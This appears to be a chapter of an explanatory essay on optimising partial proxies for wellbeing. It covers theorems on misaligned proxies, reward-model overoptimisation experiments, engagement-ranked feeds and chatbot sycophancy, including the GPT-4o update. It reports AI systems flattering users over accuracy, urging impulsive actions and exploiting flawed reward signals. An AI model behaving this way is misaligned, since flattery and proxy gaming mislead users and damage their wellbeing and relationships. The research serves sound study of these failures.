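Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who gives a machine a proxy measure that includes only some of what matters. In their model, the world has several attributes, and more of any of them makes things better. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing indefinitely, and each has a minimum level. The machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

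Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Suppose some friendship remained in that state. The machine could raise its score by taking a little of it away and spending the freed resources on pleasure, so the state wouldn't be final. The theorem applies to any continuous proxy that leaves something out and always rises with the attributes it includes, no matter how much the person cares about her friends.

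The two researchers illustrate their model with a system that recommends content, but similar arithmetic works for wellbeing. Suppose a woman's wellbeing is the sum of her pleasure, reported satisfaction, relationships and competence. None of the four can fall below 0, and their squares, which measure the resources each one uses, can add up to at most 100. Each further increase of 1 therefore uses more resources than the last. Raising relationships from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of resources, while raising them from 8 to 9 uses 17.

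She starts with 2 units each of pleasure and satisfaction and 6 each of relationships and competence. These add up to 16 units of wellbeing and use 80 of the 100 units of resources. Her assistant optimises a proxy, which is pleasure plus satisfaction. We'll assume the assistant raises both equally, spends the spare resources first, and then takes equally from relationships and competence.

| Stage | Pleasure | Satisfaction | Relationships | Competence | Proxy | Wellbeing |
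|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Everything equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Finished | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Her wellbeing rises to 20, the highest total these resources allow, and then falls below where it started. The last step is the worst trade-off, because it adds only about 0.14 to the proxy and removes all her remaining relationships and competence, which were worth 2 units.

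### Why the early gain misleads

A designer who watched only the first half of this process would have strong evidence that the proxy works, because every increase in pleasure and satisfaction came with an increase in wellbeing. If the designer extended a straight line from the start through the point where everything is equal, they would predict 22.8 units of wellbeing at the end, which is more than anyone could have.

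The early gain has two causes, and both run out. At first the assistant uses spare resources, so the woman gives up nothing. It then trades friendship for pleasure, which happens to be good for her because she has a lot of friendship and not much pleasure. When the spare resources have just run out, gaining another unit of pleasure reduces relationships by about 0.6 units. The loss is 1 unit when everything is equal and 7 units near the end. The proxy doesn't measure these losses, so the assistant accepts all of them.

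The designer also can't find the turning point by watching the proxy, because the proxy rises throughout. He would have to measure relationships and competence, which he probably left out because they were hard to measure.

The early gain isn't guaranteed either. The theorem concerns only the final outcome, so a clumsier assistant could make the woman worse off from the first day by cutting her off from her friends.

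The second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or so harmful that wellbeing falls below any given level. This tends to be true when each extra unit of something adds less wellbeing for the resources it uses than the unit before. The second is that at least one of the missing attributes can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes wellbeing below any given level. In the woman's case, the floors at 0 limit the damage to 14.1. If relationships could go far below 0, as an abusive marriage might, and each step down freed more resources for pleasure, she could lose much more.

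### Neth's criticism

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but argues that the second theorem's main condition is both too weak and too strong.

It is too weak because it can hold even when optimising the proxy does good. In Neth's example, value is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below 0, and a machine maximises happiness alone. The world ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if it started with 3 units of each but a gain if it started with 2. Similarly, if the woman with the assistant had started with only 4 units each of relationships and competence, her total would have been 12, and the assistant's final 14.1 would have been a gain. The second theorem requires floors that are low enough, and in real life they might not be.

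The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If there is a worst possible life, the theorem doesn't apply, but optimising a partial proxy can still make a person's life worse.

Neth proposes two replacements. Under "Minimal Balance", the best possible states all contain more than the minimum of something the proxy leaves out, so maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. Under "Actual Balance", the world already has more than the minimum of some feature the proxy leaves out, and any possible world with only the minimum of it would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Both conditions allow for a worst possible life, and both are easier to believe than the original.

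Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the table, the woman could have had no relationships and 5.8 units of each of the other three features, for a total of 17.3, which is more than her starting 16. The same is true if she loses only competence. Actual Balance therefore fails, but the assistant still leaves her worse off because it removes relationships and competence together. For harm, it would be enough that losing all the features the measure omits at once is worse than the status quo. This seems very plausible for wellbeing, since few people would give up every friend and every skill for more pleasure and satisfaction.

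### Proxies that include everything

Neth also points out that a proxy can be wrong in ways other than leaving things out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that pass a strict test of similarity to human values. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it with ever greater power reduces the world's expected value, as humans judge it, to the lowest possible level. This must happen for every kind of optimiser and every set of starting probabilities.

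The simplest model has a finite number of states, which people and the machine each score from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the two sets of scores differ in at most some fraction of the states. If people give no state a perfect 1 and don't score all states the same, a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee as soon as it allows a single mistake. For example, suppose the machine scores 999,999 of a million plans for the rest of a woman's life exactly as she would, but gives the worst one a 1. A powerful enough maximiser will choose that plan.

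If people do give some states a perfect score of 1, and use at least three different scores overall, the machine has to underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst one. That is one more mistake than there are perfect states. With 1,000 perfect plans among the million, it would take 1,001 mistakes, which is still only about 0.1% of the plans.

These theorems are less alarming than they sound, because they show that a catastrophic proxy can exist, and the researchers say they don't show how likely training is to produce one. They assume that a single mistake can be as large as possible and fall on the worst possible state, and that the machine can reach any state and optimise without limit. A trained model that badly overrated one terrible plan would probably misjudge similar plans too, giving testers more chances to notice. But no real model comes close to matching human judgement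 in all but one case out of a million. The text model that scored the trolley scenarios put about 18% of ordinary test pairs in the wrong order.

Another result in the paper matters more for anyone designing a flourishing index. A proxy that rises with every attribute people care about can still lead to a bad outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rates. At worst, the outcome is the least valuable state in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing.

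A proxy that includes all four parts of the woman's wellbeing can still serve her badly if its weights are very wrong. If it gives pleasure twice the weight of each of the others, the assistant will settle on about 7.6 units of pleasure and 3.8 of each of the others. The total is 18.9, only slightly below the best possible 20. If it gives pleasure ten times the weight, she ends up with about 9.9 units of pleasure and 1 of each of the others. That total is 12.8, which is lower than the 14.1 she got from the proxy that ignored relationships and competence.

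In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude that designers would have to give a very capable machine an impractical amount of information to make a fixed proxy safe. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes the machine will be able to reach, and they would need to identify good ones for a huge range of circumstances. The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. That's hard to accept for wellbeing, since anyone who knows that loneliness hurts people in one city can guess that it hurts people in another. They also prove a version in which the machine can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. They argue informally that the number of groups it would need to know about could still be enormous.

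### The rise and fall in experiments

Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model. This model works like the wellbeing functions that learned from raters' comparisons, but it predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a version of GPT-3 against each proxy. As they optimised further, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

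One of their methods, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gain in gold score follows this formula closely:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d is how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally say, α is how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's flaws cancel that improvement. The researchers chose the formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

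If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the nurse who picks the best of four greetings gets a gain of 0.64. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 greetings, and it drops to 0.38 for the program that picks from a million. These values of α and β are invented, but any positive values produce a rise and then a fall. The gain always falls to zero at twice the distance d where it peaks.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and smaller declines. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Gao and colleagues also note that regressional failure with bell-curve errors could never make the gold score fall, so a worse kind of failure must also have occurred.

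The gold score is one model's prediction of which answers people prefer, not a measure of wellbeing, so the experiment measured the gap between two rather similar models. The gap between liking an answer and living well is probably much larger. But no gold model exists to score how well a whole life goes, so nobody can plot the corresponding curve for wellbeing.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences. A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4 as the judge.

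More recent work estimates how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the earlier one, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(K, log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on optimisation pressure, measured as d² in the previous formula. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Once K reaches about log M, further pressure brings no reliable benefit and risks making things worse.

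The best achievable improvement therefore grows very slowly with extra data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the improvement by only about 41%. Optimising wellbeing much harder would require vastly more comparisons, and it takes far longer to find out which of two careers was better for someone than which of two answers she prefers.

### When a partial measure does no harm

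A partial measure can be useful if the optimisation pressure is weak enough. In the table, the assistant could stop at any point before the proxy reaches 14 and leave the woman better off than she was. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version, "Goldilocks' Law". Even if designers can communicate very little about what they value, some proxy under low enough pressure does better than an uninformed policy, provided that some of the options they start with are better than others. This is why Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit pressure, such as quantilizers, which choose among the better actions rather than always taking the best. Designers can't learn from the theorem which proxy to use or when to stop.

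A partial measure also does no harm if raising it takes nothing away from what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine has to keep the missing attributes constant, and the proxy matches how the person values the others, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The woman's assistant would then stop at 19.5, with her relationships and competence still at 6. Some tasks are like this without any special rule. A clinic that chooses its waiting-room music by how much patients enjoy it takes no time away from their friendships, because they would be sitting there anyway. This is much harder to arrange once a system controls someone's time, money or attention, since nearly everything in a good life needs some of them.

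The remaining safe case is when the parts of a good life improve together. If an assistant can make a man happier only by arranging evenings with his friends, maximising his pleasure will also improve his friendships, at least until he has no free evenings left. But this has to hold for everything the assistant can do, and past data may not show whether it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a correlation among past outcomes doesn't establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target, though it also says that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation pressure. It recommends testing a proxy under the same pressure it will face in use. For example, people whose arthritis pain eases usually sleep better, work better and see more of their friends, so a low pain score suggests that other parts of their lives are going well too. A doctor who offers only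 physiotherapy can safely aim for a low score, but a system that can also prescribe opioids could reduce the score further while leaving a patient too drowsy to see anyone.

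## Engagement as a stand-in for wellbeing

For years, companies have optimised social media feeds and video sites used by billions of people for engagement, a partial measure of wellbeing. Engagement means observed use of a product, such as clicks, viewing time or session length. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

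The usual justification for using engagement as a stand-in for wellbeing is revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. If a woman watches forty videos in a row, she presumably preferred each one to stopping. On a simple desire theory of wellbeing, the site has then done her some good. But people often do things they would rather not do, and the data on their behaviour look the same either way.

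### A platform that means well

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly all the crisps in front of him, so the host refills the bowl. The host can't tell from the bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping that someone would move them out of reach.

They turn this into a model of a platform that only wants to make its users better off, so greed can't explain its mistakes. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos, and two systems share control of her behaviour. The reflective system thinks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. The impulsive system reacts to the item in front of her. Four numbers describe the situation:

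- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that this reflective interest continues.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, which carries the user on to the next item before she considers leaving.
- W is the outside option, meaning the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.

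A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective system is interested and gains v − W per item on average. This phase lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, she has had enough, but impulse may keep her there for an average of p/(1 − p) more items. These are worth nothing to her reflective system, and each one costs her W. Her expected utility is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

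or 0 if this is negative, because she then stays away. If she does visit, the expected session length is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. With no impulsive viewing, she watches 5 items on average and gains 5 units of utility. The platform can lengthen her sessions by making its items harder to stop watching, which raises p, or by making them interesting for longer, which raises q. The table compares the two.

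| Average session | Utility if p rises and q stays at 0.8 | Utility if q rises and p stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 5 (p = 0) | 5 (q = 0.8) |
| 6 items | 4 (p = 0.5) | 6 (q = 0.83) |
| 9 items | 1 (p = 0.8) | 9 (q = 0.89) |
| 10 items | 0 (p = 0.83) | 10 (q = 0.9) |

The platform has data only for the first column. If it keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, where a visit is worth no more to her than staying away. Any further increase makes her quit, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call going "cold turkey", and her sessions drop from 10 items to none. This would baffle the people running the platform, because she was their most engaged user until she left.

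### Why more session data doesn't help

Even the full distribution of session lengths isn't enough for a platform to work out how much a user gains, because swapping p and q in the model leaves that distribution unchanged. If v is 4, a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gains 14 units per visit, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gains 2. Both watch 6 items on average and have the same proportion of short and long sessions, so the platform couldn't tell them apart by session length even after recording a million visits.

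Impulsive appeal isn't always bad, because an item that is hard to resist may also be worth watching. Suppose v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8. Utility then peaks at about 6.5 when p is 0.55 and sessions last about 6 items. A platform that maximises session length will keep raising p to about 0.9, when sessions last more than 14 items and utility is back to 0. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models.

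Engagement can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse. Suppose one good video shows a man how to mend a tap. It is worth 5 to him, he needs no more, and he gains 5 − 1 = 4. A slow ten-part series might instead be worth 1.3 per episode and hold his interest with q = 0.9. He then watches ten episodes on average and gains 0.3/0.1 = 3. The series keeps him watching longer because it takes longer to give him what he came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, it is either harder to stop consuming, or it holds people's interest for longer but is worth less per item.

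They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no item has much impulsive appeal and all items are worth about the same. A site of crossword puzzles might meet these conditions.

A platform needs evidence beyond time spent to tell whether its content is good for users. It could ask users after a session how they feel about the time they spent. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to leave. The platform could also count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions from fewer people are a bad sign. Or it could remind users to take a break. Those who are still interested will ignore the reminder, while those who are there only on impulse will often leave.

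Without such checks, a platform might make its content interesting for longer or just harder to leave. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that it is more likely to become harder to leave. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn most about what triggers them. This is an argument, not an experiment, but it fits what researchers have found on Twitter.

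### Is the reflective self always right?

The model assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the person's actual ones, which a hedonist has good reason to reject. When p is 0.8, the user watches an average of 4 items after her reflective interest has ended, and the model assigns them no value. If she enjoys each one, and that enjoyment is worth 1.5, she gains 0.5 per item over the outside option, so her visit is worth 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7 rather than 1. A tired nurse who planned to watch one episode and watched three may have had a better evening than if she had stopped at one.

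People's considered wishes can also be bad for them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, ask what a platform should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder and research indicates that dieting videos harm people like her. She may have deliberately asked for those videos. Showing them to her respects her control over her feed but probably makes her life worse.

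These objections make it harder to say how much a particular user loses, but session length is still a poor measure of wellbeing. It is wrong whenever some of the time people spend on the platform is worth less to them than what they would otherwise be doing, whichever theory of wellbeing we use to judge that.

The model's second large assumption is that each item is drawn independently from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a feed of unrelated jokes but wrong for a drama series, where the last episode is worth more to someone who has seen the first nine. It is also wrong for a feed that responds to each click. If a man watches one video of a car crash and the platform then shows him five more, p may rise during the visit, and he could lose more time than the formula predicts.

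### Choosing between temptation and enrichment

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) model which items people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item has some enrichment, the value a user really gets from it, and some temptation, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options always include something off the platform.

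Even a well-meaning platform may not help users by simply recommending the most enriching items, because users may not get around to them. One of the three researchers chose an enriching film, *Lawrence of Arabia*, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6 when she chooses.

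| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Sitcom | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling through bad news | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Studying for an exam | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Staring out of a plane window | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

If her alternative is scrolling, the best recommendation is the sitcom, which gives her 5 units of enrichment. If the platform recommended the documentary, she would scroll instead and get 1. On the plane, the best recommendation is the documentary, which gives her 9, but only if the platform doesn't also offer the sitcom. If she ought to be studying, the platform should recommend nothing, since even the documentary would tempt her away from something better.

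Anwar and his co-authors prove that a platform with all this information should choose, at each step, whatever adds the most expected enrichment after allowing for what the user will actually pick. Real platforms don't have the information, so the researchers propose estimating it from the difference between people's choices and their ratings. This works if people think more about enrichment when they rate a film than when they choose one. The method outperformed others in simulations and on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, but these tests don't show that it leaves users better off. The researchers also say it suits sites like YouTube better than social networks, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing.

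A company that adopted this method would have to recommend nothing to the student. This would be right for her, but the company would lose a visit, so a business might prefer not to know her enrichment scores.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

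Users liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found that the algorithm raised engagement. The experiment randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in 2023, after Twitter had become X.

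So the ranking raised use much more clearly than it raised satisfaction, and for political tweets it lowered satisfaction. This is only fairly mild evidence against revealed preference, because users preferred the algorithm's selection overall.

The effects on readers' emotions suggest that engagement is a poor measure even of short-term pleasure, and that an algorithm designed only to make people feel good in the moment would have chosen different tweets. The tweets this algorithm chose made readers a little happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also made them angrier, by 0.27, as well as sadder and more anxious.

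The researchers then simulated one alternative feed by keeping the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see from their pool of roughly twenty. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger and left readers happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Users might welcome civil tweets from their opponents, but a pool of twenty, half of them picked for engagement, may not contain many.

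The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. To learn whether heavy use of these products makes people's lives worse, researchers have to change how much people use them.

### What happens when people use social media less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran such an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. They tracked the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave some people an app that let them set daily time limits, which they mostly couldn't override until the next day.

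The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after it ended, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. So part of what looks like preference is habit, which the two-system model leaves out.

The time limits are better evidence of a conflict within the user, because nobody was paid to set them. Of the people who had the feature, 78% set limits that constrained their use, and kept doing so until the end of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks, which is hard to explain if their use of Instagram already showed what they wanted.

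Allcott and two co-authors used these results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. The participants may also not be typical, because they volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements during the first months of the pandemic.

People in the control group repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day. The error is small, but it weakens the only protection users have in the two-system model, which is that they quit when visits stop being worthwhile. Suppose v is 2 and q is 0.8, as before, and a man believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.85. He keeps coming back because he expects to gain 1 unit from each visit, but he actually loses about 0.7.

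The effects on wellbeing were less impressive. People paid to cut down scored higher on an index of subjective wellbeing, but only concentration and avoiding distraction clearly improved. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression showed no statistically significant change. Perhaps people replaced scrolling with things they enjoyed about as much, which in the model would mean that W is low. They may also have wanted to cut down for reasons other than happiness, such as getting more work done. But the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, because by the usual rule for sample sizes, a comparison of two groups of 1,000 can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.13 standard deviations.

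Larger experiments find a smaller benefit. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials from before the 2020 US election. They involved more than 35,000 people, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). Some participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the control groups did so for only the first week. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and the same time off Instagram improved it by 0.041.

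If we picked one person at random from each group in the Facebook study, the one who had stayed off longer would be in the better emotional state about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if deactivation did nothing. The effect may have been larger for some people. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook benefit came from people over 35 and the Instagram benefit from women under 25, but such results often fail to replicate.

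*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier, separate experiment, which also found that leaving Facebook improved subjective wellbeing. Together, these results support the claim that people use social media more than they want to, and that using it less makes them slightly happier on average. They don't support the idea that engagement has made most users miserable. We also can't tell from them how much of the harm comes from ranking, because people who deactivate Facebook lose the algorithm, the advertisements and posts from friends and family all at once.

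### Changing the feed and keeping the platform

Trials that change only the ranking can separate these causes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent one, which ran for six months around the 2024 US election. It used a browser extension to assign 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, and another added news from reliable sources.

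The researchers found no effect on wellbeing when they pooled results from the five feeds. Hostility between supporters of different parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points, enough to undo roughly two and a half years of its average growth in the United States. The "prosocial" feeds may have been better for the country, even though people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

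The null result on wellbeing is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news, so none was meant to make users happier. The extension worked only on computers, so participants could still scroll through the ordinary feeds on their phones.

The effects on engagement were mixed. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers don't know why X was different. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief and stayed longer. If he is right, X had pushed its engagement ranking so far that it was reducing engagement, much like the platform that raises p until its users quit.

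A trial on Bluesky, a smaller social network, had a more encouraging result for users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that William Brady and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 people to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by engagement and another was chronological. The third showed less from the most politically extreme accounts, which engagement ranking tends to promote, without judging the content of individual posts. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and made users worse at judging what other people thought was normal. The other two feeds exposed people to less of this material and still gave them a good experience of the platform. Enjoying Bluesky is not the same as living well, but the result does mean that a company could remove some of the anger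 without making its product worse to use.

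## User approval as a stand-in for wellbeing: evidence from chatbots

Unlike a company counting clicks, chatbot developers can ask people what they thought of an answer. A thumbs-up is better evidence than a click, because someone may linger on a furious post they hate. But people usually press the button seconds after reading, before they have acted on the answer, so their approval mostly reflects how the answer looks at that moment.

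### How ratings become behaviour

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describe roughly the same training process:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from a huge amount of text, and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. People compare or rate the model's answers, usually just after reading them. They may be paid raters or ordinary users.
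3. A reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings.

Step 2 leaves out later effects. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister and asks a chatbot whether to send her an angry message. He would give 8 out of 10 to an answer that tells him to go ahead, and 6 to one that explains why she might be upset. A year later he and his sister may have stopped speaking, but nobody adds this to the rating, so the reward model is trained only on the 8 and the 6. More ratings like these would help it predict ratings, but would add no information about what happened to him and his sister. This problem is therefore separate from over-optimisation of a flawed reward model, and would remain even if the reward model predicted every rating perfectly.

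Ratings can still reflect later effects if the rater thinks about them. Suppose a flattering answer feels 2 points better to the man now than a candid one, but lowers his wellbeing by 3 points later. If he foresees a third of that loss, he will rate the flattering answer 2 − 1 = 1 point higher, and training will favour it, although it leaves him 1 point worse off overall. He would have to foresee more than two-thirds of the loss to prefer the candid answer. A calm, well-instructed paid rater might foresee more of it than an angry brother, though she knows less about the family. Harm to his sister affects the rating only as far as the rater cares about her.

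Showing that approval and wellbeing conflict takes more than finding unhappy people who like their chatbots. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to different chatbots or conversations, record their approval at the time, and measure their wellbeing later. Approval would have to be higher in the group that ended up worse off. Hardly any research on chatbots does all of this.

### The GPT-4o update

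On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

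Changes that pass separately can fail together, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a candid answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. Suppose also that two changes each shift 15% of the weight to the thumbs ratings. With either change alone, the candid answer wins by 6.55 to 5.6. With both, the flattering answer wins by 6.2 to 6.1.

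Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. By Sunday 27 April it had decided this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

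OpenAI's shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It presents thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, while the longer account says the update added a signal based on them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took this to be the first time OpenAI had added such a signal, and he thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky.

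The case is good evidence that a model can pass a short test of user approval while behaving in ways its developer rejects a few days later, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to see whether the flattery went away. OpenAI also did not report how the update affected anyone's wellbeing.

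OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users like the new version. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, however, and a user who has come to depend on flattery may be satisfied for years.

### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to measure how common flattery is. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. On average, the models sided with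 the poster in 51% of these cases. The models belonged to GPT-4o's generation, so the percentages may not describe current chatbots.

The researchers then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where most readers had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

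In the third experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became about 1 point surer, on a 7-point scale, that they had been right. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet across the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that the advice came from a human changed the effect on their judgement. A developer therefore probably couldn't fix the problem by making the chatbot sound more formal.

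Because people were assigned at random, we can be fairly confident that the content of the advice caused both the approval and the stubbornness. But the experiments compared endorsement only with criticism, not with neutral advice, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry.

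The experiments also measured what people intended to do just after the advice, not how their relationships or wellbeing turned out. In the third experiment, nobody established who was at fault. For example, a woman whose brother borrowed her savings and lied about it may be right not to apologise, and a chatbot that talks her into apologising may not do her any good. Still, most people who fall out with someone close to them would probably benefit from making up, so the results suggest, but don't demonstrate, a conflict between approval and later wellbeing.

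### What Claude's users approve of

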